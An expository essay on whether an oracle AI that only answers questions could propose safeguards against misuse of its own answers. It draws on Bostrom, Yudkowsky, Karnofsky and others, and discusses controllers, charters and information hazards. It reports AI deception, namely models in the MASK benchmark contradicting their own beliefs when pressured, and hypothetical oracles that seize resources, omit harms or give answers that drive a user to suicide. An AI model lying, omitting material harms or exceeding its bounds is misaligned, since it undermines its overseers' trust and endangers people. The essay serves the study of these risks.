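# Can a truthful question-answering AI propose safeguards against misuse of its own answers?

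## What a question-answering AI is and what counts as misusing it

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't operate machinery, spend money or give orders to other computers, so its answers change things only if somebody reads them and acts. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

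An AI far more capable than its makers could do great damage if it acted on the wrong aims, and an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, seems easier to contain than one that acts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Another danger comes from the people who question it, here called askers, who could use a perfectly reliable oracle to learn how to rob, kill or take power. In 2005 Bostrom suggested that askers who worried about such misuse could ask the oracle for advice on it.

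### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two other kinds of machine, the genie and the sovereign. Grace (2014) summarised the comparison for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may lie far in the future. If a town wants a bridge, an oracle returns a design, and the town's engineers decide whether to build it. A genie builds the bridge and stops. A sovereign works out for itself what transport the region will need, perhaps for decades ahead, and provides it.

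The three kinds differ less in ability than this suggests. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, but a general oracle could supply the plans for nearly anything a genie could do, and people could carry them out. Grace reports that each kind could more or less imitate the others. The main difference is where a human makes a decision. With an oracle, someone has to read each answer and choose to act on it, which protects everyone from the machine but gives the reader a great deal of power. The book acknowledges that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended, and that the three kinds become harder to rank for safety once the risk of depending on a single human is counted.

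### True, honest and intended answers

An answer is true if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the system believes. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research, Evans illustrates the difference with a system that believes the Earth is flat. If the system says so, it is honest but wrong. If it says the Earth is round in order to do better on science quizzes, its answer is true but dishonest.

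Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction into logical form, with a third property to connect the two:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system is truthful if it is both honest, saying only what it believes, and free from delusion, believing only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system can state a falsehood it believes. In practice, "truthful" also covers systems that rarely state falsehoods, because nobody can say much without sometimes being wrong. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because an honesty standard has a loophole. If a system is rewarded for saying something false and penalized for saying what it does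 not believe, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood.

A system that never says anything meets all these definitions, provided it has no false beliefs. Truthfulness in this narrow sense almost never requires a system to reveal a particular fact, because the system can decline to answer. So a truthful oracle need not volunteer that a plan will get people killed, or mention a safeguard that nobody asked about. We could expect that only from an oracle that is also what Evans calls candid, meaning willing to answer as well as it can.

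*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowing more does not make a language model more honest. The researchers gave each model a reason to misstate a checkable fact, such as a request to draft a press statement that would read better with the facts changed. They also asked about the same fact three times without that pressure, to establish what the model believed and whether the belief was stable. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. Among the ten models in their main table, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not hold for current models. The method also catches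 only outright falsehoods, so a question-answering AI that recommended a safeguard but left out its main weakness would pass.

An intended answer is an answer to what the asker meant, in terms the asker understands. Suppose an official asks, "How can we make sure that nobody misuses your answers?" and the oracle replies, "Switch me off." The reply is true and may be honest, but it is not an intended answer, because the official wanted a way to keep using the oracle. A ten-thousand-page proof in a notation that nobody can read would not be an intended answer either, because the official could not understand it.

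Ordinary training does not guarantee even honest answers on hard questions. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if developers train a system only on questions that people can reliably answer, "report what you know" and "say what a human would say" fit the training data about equally well. The two policies give different answers on questions that humans could not have answered alone, and how to govern a question-answering AI much cleverer than its users may well be such a question.

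### When the machine works and people do harm

Suppose a general asks which officers would refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the oracle's answer passes every one of these tests. The oracle has not malfunctioned, since its list of officers is true, matches the oracle's best estimate, and is exactly what the general wanted.

Here, misuse means harm that people do deliberately with correct answers. Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not want. The LessWrong entry gives an extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An oracle whose goal was to hold correct beliefs might conclude that it could answer a question better by turning all the matter around it, including people, into computing hardware. Engineers could in principle fix that problem by building the AI differently, but they cannot prevent misuse by making the answers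 more correct, because better answers help people who intend harm as much as they help anyone else.

Early work on oracles paid more attention to the dangers of the machine itself than to misuse by its owners. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong grants that owners might use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways, but he focuses on how dangerous the oracle is and whether confining it helps. The two problems are connected, because an oracle with its own aims could recommend safeguards that served those aims. Bostrom's suggestion therefore makes most sense for an oracle whose answers people already have good reason to trust.

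Truthfulness only partly prevents people from using a question-answering AI to produce lies. A truthful AI will not assert a false rumour, but the question "Which false rumour would these voters most readily believe?" has a true answer, and the asker can then spread that rumour.

Bostrom (2011) introduced the general term for this sort of harm, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards*. He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or only an idea. The thought of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough to guide a capable physicist. Bostrom excludes rightful harm. For example, police who learn where a burglar is hiding can harm him by arresting him, but few people would call that a misuse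 of the information. The exception is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge which harms are rightful, and with an oracle that is likely to be whoever runs it.

### Three kinds of misuser

The most familiar misuser is an outsider who gains access, such as a thief who steals a password or a spy who copies answers meant for others. Bostrom calls the military version "enemy hazard": a country pays for research, and its adversary obtains the results and uses them against it in war. The people who run an oracle can use ordinary security tools against outsiders, and they have good reason to, because the theft hurts them too.

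An authorised asker is harder to deal with. A biologist with a valid account and a plausible research project might ask for exactly what a poisoner would need, and access controls would not stop her because she is allowed to use the system. The natural remedy is a charter, a written set of rules on who may consult the oracle, about what, and under whose review. It could require a second person to approve certain questions, or keep a record of every question for inspectors. A safeguard is any rule, institution or technical device meant to prevent misuse, including measures like these.

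The controllers are the people or bodies that decide who may ask, what they may ask and whether the safeguards stay on. They are often askers too. They are the hardest case because every safeguard that works against the thief or the biologist depends on the controllers to run it. If they want to misuse the oracle, they can approve their own questions, edit the records or suspend the charter. They also decide whether to ask the oracle for a safeguard and whether anyone else hears the reply.

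An oracle could be misused even if its first controllers have good character, because it would pass to their successors along with the answers already on file. Bostrom gives the example of a government database that works as specified. Citizens may trust the government that builds it but still fear the governments that inherit it, and he asks the reader to imagine what a twenty-first-century Stalin could do with a population's emails and search queries.

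Controllers can also use safety as a pretext for secrecy. Because some answers really are too dangerous to publish, outsiders may be unable to tell a prudent refusal to publish from one meant to secure a private advantage. Bostrom, who takes information hazards more seriously than most, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets is a source of power for insiders.

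A would-be dictator has always needed advisers and officers, some of whom refuse to go along, and an oracle may weaken this check too. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's summary, thought that putting a narcissistic, aggressive leader in charge of an oracle or a genie would likely lead to dictatorship, and concluded that people should want a machine able to refuse a genocidal command. A truthful oracle could refuse, since truthfulness permits silence, but its controllers decide whether it keeps that ability. Another reader in the same discussion considered a safeguard like nuclear launch keys, which several people must turn together, but saw that each keyholder would need some way to know that the others are honest.

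Misuse by an oracle's controllers is in one way easier to guard against than theft, because controllers are few and usually known by name, while thieves are many and hidden. Controllers also seldom all want the same thing. A minister, a company board and a security service may each fear what the others would do with the oracle, which gives them some reason to accept limits on themselves. How much this helps depends largely on how far their rivalry extends.

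### Four questions about the oracle's advice

An adequate safeguard holds misuse down to a level that the people exposed to it could accept, and still leaves the oracle worth consulting. Switching the oracle off would prevent its misuse but fail the second condition. There may be no adequate safeguard. If a single answer were enough for a small group to kill millions, and the questions leading to it looked just like a vaccine developer's, no charter could separate the misusers from the legitimate askers. A truthful oracle asked for an adequate safeguard would then have to reply that none exists, or not answer. The reply could itself do harm, because a misuser would learn from it that nothing stands in the way. Not answering might not hide much either, if everyone knew that the oracle offered a safeguard whenever it had one.

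The oracle may be unable to find a safeguard even if one exists. Whether a rule works depends on how people respond to it, so finding safeguards requires predicting what officials, rivals and thieves will do as much as it requires technical knowledge. It may also require more than prediction. The LessWrong entry distinguishes a predictor, which estimates what will happen, from an advisor, which works out what people ought to do. According to the entry, an advisor needs a complete specification of human values. Writers disagreed for years about whether useful advice requires such a specification, and about whether anyone could even specify what an accurate answer is.

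Stating a safeguard can help the people it is meant to stop. A misuser could learn which questions are most worth asking from a list of those the oracle must never answer. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one, and the search gets shorter the better the defenders identify their worst weaknesses. Hiding the list can also backfire, because a visible effort to conceal an idea suggests that the idea is valuable. Secrecy is barely an option when the danger comes from the oracle's controllers, because the advice is addressed to them.

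Finally, it is unclear whether the people whom the safeguard restrains will adopt it and keep it. Unlike a genie or a sovereign, an oracle cannot enforce a charter, because it only answers questions, which is also what made it look safe. Even its best charter has no effect until somebody with power puts it into force. Controllers might do that early on, while they share power and none of them knows who will come out ahead. Keeping the charter in force will be harder once one of them does know.

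## The 2005 proposal to ask the AI how its use should be governed

Bostrom made the suggestion in December 2005, at the end of an email to SL4, a mailing list about AI far more capable than humans. He was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Michael Wilson, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had told the list that another proposal resembled Bostrom's "preferred option" of building an oracle, and had criticised that option. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) quoted the criticism and answered it in about a page.

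Bostrom began by writing that "preferred option" might be too strong, because he had no settled opinion on the matter. In a later online comment, he still claimed only that the idea had some merit, that the arguments he had heard against it had not convinced him, and that it deserved more thought.

### Wilson's objections

Wilson expected an oracle to be hard to build, though much easier than the AI Yudkowsky wanted, which would act for humanity as a whole. He was more worried about what would happen once people had an oracle. He argued that if they asked it for a plan, they would let it reshape the world to the extent of their own abilities.

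Suppose a mayor asks for a plan to end traffic jams. The oracle searches far more plans than any planning office could and returns the one that best fits its interpretation of the question. When the mayor carries it out, the city changes about as much as it would if the oracle were mayor. If the plan ends traffic jams by driving employers out of town, the mayor may not notice until they have gone. Wilson called this a "marginally diluted" form of the problem any acting AI would have in understanding what people intend, and he complained that an oracle's designers would make no direct effort to solve it.

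The objection applies to Bostrom's own suggestion, because "How should we govern your use?" is also a request for a plan. An official who adopts a charter written by the oracle has let it choose one set of rules out of an enormous number. A more cautious official could draft three charters herself and ask what would happen under each. Bostrom may have had something like this in mind, since he liked the idea of a superintelligence telling us "what would happen if we did various things" before anyone did them. This gives the oracle much less room to steer the outcome, but its forecasts won't produce a good charter if all three drafts are bad.

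Wilson also thought it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle generally available, or even to let the public know that one existed and that experts could use it. Abuse would be unavoidable and brief, because "some fool" would soon ask how to build a seed AI (an AI that repeatedly improves its own design) to serve his own goals. After that, it would hardly matter who could question the oracle, since the new AI could act without anyone's permission.

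He still thought an oracle would probably lower the risk of a project to build a safe AI that takes actions, if sufficiently moral and cautious researchers built the oracle and used it in secret.

### Bostrom's answers

Bostrom agreed that askers would be very powerful and that somebody would have to limit the right to ask, so that a terrorist could not ask for the best way to destroy the world. But he denied that this counted against oracles in particular. It might be hard to get the best people to decide which questions the oracle receives, but it is just as hard to get them to build the first advanced AI of any other kind. He therefore took the controlling group as given, whether the Singularity Institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations, and asked what it should build.

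He thought an oracle's goal seemed much easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it. His example was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and information sources, and print it on ten pages. He granted that the plan depended on finding safe rules to prevent disasters such as the machine turning the universe into computing hardware. With those rules in place, people could ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI.

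All the limits in this sketch apply to the machine. It can't run for six seconds or borrow another computer, but anyone may read the ten pages. Readers of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a later post on LessWrong, argued over this. One comment in the discussion claimed that Hitler and Gandhi would agree on the same instruction, to stay inside the box and answer accurately. The response was an unfinished list of questions that the oracle would have to refuse. People with opposite aims can agree on the instruction because it leaves their aims out, which is also why it does nothing to prevent misuse.

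Bostrom's answer on unwise askers is weaker. He admitted that they might ask dangerous questions, but argued that they would presumably otherwise build an unsafe world-transforming AI directly. That may be true of a reckless AI laboratory, but not of a poisoner or a minister who could easily type a question into an advanced AI but could never build one. Giving such people access to the oracle would create a new danger, so the case for it depends on keeping them away from it.

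Wilson's remedy was secrecy, which would keep out thieves and fools but leave everything to the character of the researchers, because nobody outside would know there was anything to inspect. The secret also might not last. In the same month, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, predicted that if the Singularity Institute reached advanced AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they carried on or published. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote that this had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. He added that researchers had since published so much cryptography that the government had more or less given up trying to suppress it. The precedent suggests that a state can silence one project without keeping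 the knowledge to itself. Either way, Wilson's moral and cautious researchers would no longer decide what to ask.

### The Last Judge

In the final paragraph of his email, Bostrom wrote that it takes a fairly high level of responsibility to worry about what he called the Last Judge problem, and that askers who did worry about it could try asking the oracle how to solve it.

The Last Judge comes from a plan for an AI that would act on its own. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those predicted wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B.

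Such an AI might work exactly as its programmers designed it and still harm people. The programmers could look at the predicted future before starting the AI, but their present-day prejudices could lead them to reject it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. One possible compromise is a Last Judge, a person the programmers pick for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

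The judge gets only one bit, a yes or no, because anyone who could demand changes would in effect rule the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. But people who can use an off switch repeatedly gain some power to steer. Programmers who try three versions of the AI and keep the one whose outcome they like have log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would allow three tries but thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen, which would give them four bits.

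Yudkowsky thought that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely. The judge might get the answer wrong. In one of his examples, the AI turns infants into strange superintelligent beings instead of letting them grow up as humans, and the judge has to decide whether their parents' grief is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not answer all ten correctly. The judge might also be tempted to meddle, for example if he were religious and discovered that the predicted future had no place for his religion.

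Only the temptation to meddle closely resembles misuse. A Last Judge and an oracle's controllers both stand between a powerful machine and everyone else, with no one overseeing them, and both could influence the outcome for their own benefit. But a judge who makes an honest mistake about the infants has not misused anything, because misuse is deliberate.

An asker also has far more room to steer than the Last Judge. Someone who makes twenty decisions in a row, each between two courses of action and each after reading the oracle's forecast, picks one of 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. That amounts to twenty bits of choice, while the Last Judge has one. So Bostrom's sentence, read strictly, offers help with a problem that only partly overlaps with misuse. Extending it to misuse is natural, because his previous paragraph discusses terrorists and the power of askers, but the extension makes the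 oracle's task harder.

Bostrom added that one could use an oracle without becoming a Last Judge. This is true when the request is for a cancer drug, which doctors can test on a few patients and withdraw if it fails, but it is less clearly true when the request is for a charter. The people who asked for the charter have to read it and decide, on behalf of everyone it would bind, whether to adopt it. They are in a better position than Yudkowsky's Last Judge only if they can still change the charter afterwards.

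### The suggestion as an argument

Bostrom wrote only that worried askers could try asking. To get from there to the claim that an oracle can protect people from its own misuse takes at least six premises:

1. Somebody will control the first very capable AI, whatever kind of AI it is.
2. An oracle that gives true and intended answers is easier to build than an AI that can safely act on its own.
3. The controllers can keep dangerous questions away from the oracle until it has given its advice.
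4. Some of the people who may ask care enough about misuse to ask how to prevent it.
5. An adequate safeguard exists, and the oracle can find it and explain it without helping misusers more than it hinders them.
6. The controllers adopt the safeguard and keep to it.

The conclusion is that if the controllers build an oracle and ask it how to govern its use, they will end up with an adequate safeguard in place.

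Presumably somebody will control the first advanced AI, but several groups may share control, or it may soon pass to another group. Hibbard named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as more likely to build it first than the Singularity Institute, and asked how one group's restraint would stop the others. A charter governing the use of one oracle would not bind the owners of later ones.

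Wilson and Bostrom both thought an oracle looked easier to build than a safe AI that acts, but neither claimed to have shown this. In his later comment, Bostrom said that simply telling a machine to give the most correct and informative answers, without constraints against disastrous side effects, was "clearly unworkable". He thought such constraints might be easier to specify than a full set of human values, but said he was not at all sure. Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) and doubted that oracles added much safety.

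Bostrom's remark about responsibility points to a problem with the premise that some askers will care. People responsible enough to ask how to prevent misuse are the least likely to misuse the oracle, while a general planning a coup will not ask. The premise still holds if controllers fear one another. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that you would want the other side's oracle to refuse certain questions, even though you want your own to answer much the same ones. A controller with no doubts about his own virtue might therefore ask for rules to restrain his colleagues and then find that the rules also restrain him.

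Yudkowsky has a method that would help such a controller word the question. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one, and then follow it. He, in turn, asks what advice he would give them and follows that. He would also delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so that nobody could recommend himself as ruler. A controller could likewise ask, "What rules should govern an oracle that belongs to people I distrust?" and adopt the answer. The method works only for people who are already somewhat afraid of their own mistakes, as Yudkowsky says of his imaginary terrorists.

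Bostrom gave no argument that an adequate safeguard exists or that an oracle could find one. He seems to have assumed that a machine able to find a cure for cancer could also give good advice about institutions. Perhaps it could, but that advice is harder to check than a cure. Controllers may not learn that a charter is bad until someone has evaded it. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. To follow it, controllers would first have to try the oracle's advice on something less dangerous, such as governing access to a laboratory's pathogen samples, and compare the results with those of human-written rules.

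Bostrom's only comment on whether controllers would adopt the advice was that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly world-transforming AI. That is plausible because asking requires almost nothing of them, though following the answer may mean giving up a good deal of power.

Bostrom's proposal, which is modestly worded, assumes less than this. Asking the oracle is worth a try if it might help and is unlikely to do harm, and for that it is enough that a safeguard may exist and that the controllers may adopt it. But the oracle has to be running, with someone able to question it, before it can be asked about safeguards, so even a cautious trial requires the controllers to keep dangerous questions away in the meantime.

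### The first limit on who may ask

The oracle gives advice on access only when someone asks it a question, so someone must already have access. Some arrangement determines who that is, even if it is just who has the key to the room. The oracle can therefore only suggest improvements to an arrangement that already exists.

Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty with his own plan. He hoped that his AI could be asked to design its own replacement once it could predict what people would want. But he wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that finding the best version requires a satisfactory first one. He did not think this ruled out the plan, because the programmers did not have to get the first version exactly right and could work on it for years before it rewrote itself.

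Bostrom could make a similar reply. The first limit has to do much less than the final charter. Suppose five people from organizations that distrust one another meet in one room. They ask the oracle only about how to govern it, all five have to agree on the wording of the questions, and all five read the printout before anyone leaves. These rules would be useless for running an oracle day to day. The group couldn't use them to distinguish a vaccine developer from a poisoner, but it doesn't need to yet, because for now it refuses every question about biology. The rules only have to hold for a few weeks, among five people who are watching each other. The basic idea is familiar, since AI companies already put simple limits on who may use some of their models.

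How well this works depends heavily on the risk of misuse at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the controllers consult the oracle in rounds, each round carries some chance of serious misuse, and the advice from each round halves that chance in the next.

- With a 5% chance in the first round, the total chance of misuse stays just under 10% however many rounds follow, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never exceeds 10.
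- If the advice never helps and the chance stays at 5%, the total reaches 64% after twenty rounds (1 − 0.95²⁰).
- With a 50% chance in the first round, the total is about 71% even though the advice halves the chance every time.

The reply fails if the first limit is too weak to prevent misuse during the first few questions, however good the later advice would have been. Wilson's fool with his seed AI, for example, needs only one answer, which can't be taken back.

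The proposal also fails if the people who control access under the first limit like being the only ones with access, because they can choose not to ask the AI for a better charter, or ignore its answer.

The wording of the question can spoil the result in a less obvious way. If five ministers ask how to stop other people from misusing the oracle, an accurate answer may leave the ministers' own privileges better protected. Yudkowsky conceded that his own plan had a similar problem. Different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, so the programmers' first choice could have a huge effect. He was content with that as long as people ended up in a pleasant world, but people bound by a charter may care more about which end point they get.

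His rule of thumb for choosing a start was to avoid steps that nobody can reverse. He wanted the first version of his AI to act on humanity's shared wishes rather than grant each person's wishes separately, because people acting together could later switch to individual wishes, but individuals acting alone could not rewrite the rules that bound them all. For an oracle, the rule favours shared control at the beginning. Five controllers can later vote to hand the oracle to one of them, but a single controller has little reason to share it. The drawback is that if every change needs all five votes, any one controller can block a better charter.

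## Whether good advice requires the AI to know human values, 2008 to 2014

Suppose an oracle's first controllers ask it for a better charter to govern access to it. This is harder than a question about bridges or proteins because, to recommend one charter over another, the oracle has to weigh the harm each would prevent against the good each would block, and people disagree about those weights. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an oracle able to answer such questions would need almost everything that a safe acting AI needs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that a machine could report the options and leave the choice to its user.

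### Why an oracle needs goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. People who proposed such oracles to him usually began by saying they would need no goals. But an oracle working on a cancer drug has to choose which evidence to examine and which ideas to pursue, then pick one answer from an astronomical number of possibilities. Nearly all of those are useless, so something in the machine has to steer it towards the few useful ones.

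He thought people overlook the steering because answering feels effortless. If someone asks you the time, you glance at your watch and say "7:30" without noticing any goal, even though you wanted to answer, had bought the watch, and had learned as an infant to turn your head.

A goal of answering questions can go badly wrong if the AI takes it literally. For example, the AI could answer a great many questions well by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy ones. The usual suggestion is a rule that the AI must affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky pointed out that no physical machine can obey this rule. A spinning hard drive moves objects outside the room by the width of a few neutrons, and chaotic physics can turn such small movements into large effects. If the AI treats any outside effect as infinitely bad, everything it could do is infinitely bad, and the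 rule gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. A workable rule has to separate the effects that matter from those that don't, which requires a judgement about what people care about. Yudkowsky said that building an oracle involved much of the work its supporters hoped to skip, not that it was impossible.

Yudkowsky also asked whether an oracle giving advice would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as the asker does, enough to warn her if she was about to lose something valuable. If it wouldn't, she may get a plan that destroys something she never thought to mention. If it would, the oracle already knows what people should do, and he saw little point in having humans think up the questions. He called an oracle "FAI-complete" if building it would require solving the whole problem of friendly AI, meaning AI that acts on human values. His example was an oracle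 that could correctly answer a request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing.

A request for a charter is much narrower than that. A constitutional lawyer can give a new country decent advice without a full theory of right and wrong because she shares most of her clients' common sense. Nobody has to tell her not to propose jailing every army officer to prevent coups. An oracle has that common sense only if its makers somehow put it there.

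Yudkowsky also distrusted the people who would ask the questions. He noted that politicians can launch nuclear weapons they could not have invented, and he had little confidence in people using human judgement to direct superhuman abilities. He preferred an AI that acted on the right values and managed the consequences itself. A reader commented under the post that even a friendly oracle could cause havoc if somebody asked how to take over the world and got an answer that worked.

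### Karnofsky's tool

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps to explain his alternative. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting. The program isn't designed to get her to take the route, so deceiving her would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. He thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the execution, because almost all existing software allowed it. If a tool needed more data, it could print a proposal for collecting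 it and wait for a decision.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen meant either a hostile AI locked in a box or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool would not want anything. But it is still an oracle in the broader sense, because it only outputs answers, so his argument applies to the safeguard question.

He suggested, much as Bostrom did, that a very capable tool could help so much with the theory of friendly AI that all the earlier work would become irrelevant. He thought it would also let people test an acting AI's goals before switching the AI on, and he distrusted any plan without such tests. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an acting AI was friendly, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He admitted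 that he had no tight argument for this, and Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that all those people would miss something. Trials do suit charters, because controllers can run a charter for three months and then amend it, which they could not do with an AI that had already remade the world.

Karnofsky said less about misuse. A route planner will give directions to a burglar as readily as to an ambulance driver. He did consider people who might build an agent to gain power before their rivals. He argued that such people would already be ignoring ordinary caution and so would be unlikely to use a theory of friendliness, and that the proper remedy was security to prevent anyone from launching an unsafe agent. That seems right about outsiders and reckless programmers, but security does not help much when the people in charge of it want the power themselves.

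### Effects that nobody asked about

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) identified four components of Karnofsky's tool that nobody had explained how to build. The components are for understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for a good plan and explaining the plan to the user.

Yudkowsky thought that explaining an AI's advice was harder than it looked. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an oracle recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as claimed. Rewarding the machine for answers that people understand and believe creates other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The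 AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and the patient kills himself in despair. This makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

In the discussion below the reply, Karnofsky proposed that the program compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People would keep adjusting the program until its plan looked safe and desirable, then carry out the plan by other means.

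Yudkowsky objected that people who ask about a plan's effects want to hear only about the ones that matter to them, so the program has to know which those are. Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. An AI that does not know people value music might describe both plans in the same words. It might also offer to free up a lot of computer storage without mentioning that it would do so by overwriting everyone's music. Asking for every effect would not solve the problem, because any action has too many to list.

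The oracle's answers can leave out a charter's harms in the same way. Suppose the charter prevents coups mainly by having the security service read every asker's private mail. If the controllers ask only about coups, the oracle can truthfully report a low risk without mentioning the mail.

Karnofsky replied that programmers had dealt with this kind of problem many times. His example was Google Maps, which does not think as a person does but still shows people what they need to know about a route. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the program that won a million-dollar competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the program's makers had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky produced evidence to settle the question.

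Language models have since made part of the problem look easier, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A current chatbot would very probably mention the grandmother's music. But a system that knows what people care about may still omit such details. In the MASK tests, models often contradicted their own accurate beliefs when they were given a reason to.

### Accuracy and strict truth

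In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom faced a related difficulty in defining an accurate answer. They distinguished informative accuracy from strict truth, and held that an oracle must understand human concepts to be informatively accurate.

If someone asks the oracle how many people live in a town of 50,312, "more than three" would be true but useless, and "50,000" would usually be good enough even though it is strictly false. That figure is close enough for planning a bus service, but not for deciding whether the town has passed the 50,300 inhabitants it needs for a second seat in parliament. The right degree of precision depends on what the asker will do with the number, so the oracle can't choose it without some understanding of human purposes.

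The same thing happens if a minister asks, "Will this charter prevent all misuse?" The strictly true answer is almost always no, because any charter might fail once, but she wants to know how often it would fail, who would evade it and how much harm they would do. To tell her, the oracle has to know what she counts as harm.

Good advice does require the AI to know human values, but this is a weaker requirement than caring about consequences as the asker does. An anthropologist can learn what matters to the people of a village and report it accurately without coming to share their preferences. An oracle could similarly know that people value music, privacy and their families without having to decide how much privacy they should give up to prevent a coup.

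Mistakes in an AI's knowledge of human values are hard to see. Grace discusses a similar case in *Superintelligence 15*, where a genie describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie must choose what to include. If it is wrong about what people value and doesn't know where it is wrong, it may omit a detail that would have made them refuse. The description helps mainly when the genie suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure. An oracle that describes the effects of a charter has the same limitation.

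### The first owners

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that the first group to own an oracle would hold immense power and face pressure to cut corners. For example, its charter might require a week-long outside review of every question while a rival is three months from finishing its own oracle. Each review would then seem to shrink the group's lead. The group may sincerely believe that the world is safer if it stays ahead, and skipping reviews is the easiest way to save time. So it may abandon a safeguard that it accepted before it had competitors.

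Bostrom's comparison of different kinds of AI in *Superintelligence*, two years later, suggests why a better oracle would not remove the danger. According to unsigned reading notes on the book, titled *From Superinelligence* [sic], oracles and genies both give their operator great power, perhaps enough to dominate everyone else, but little protection against the operator's own foolishness. A sovereign is also a source of great power, but its operator can no longer hijack it once it is running. It might even carry out arrangements that people had chosen behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them would benefit.

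However, a sovereign has a much greater need to understand what people intend, and its makers have to get this right on the first try. The more a machine protects people from its owners, the more those people depend on it having the right values. An oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts a disaster, which the notes list as one variation, falls in between, because its makers have to specify what counts as a disaster but not what an ideal world looks like. An ordinary oracle leaves all such judgements to people, so its owners can misuse it, but mistaken values in the machine also do less damage.

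### Asking for a forecast instead

Controllers who do not want the oracle to judge what is good can ask it, "If we adopt charter C, how likely is a seizure of power within ten years?" instead of "How should access to you be governed?" An oracle could estimate that probability even if it had no preference for or against coups. This is close to what Bostrom liked about oracles in 2005 and to what Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

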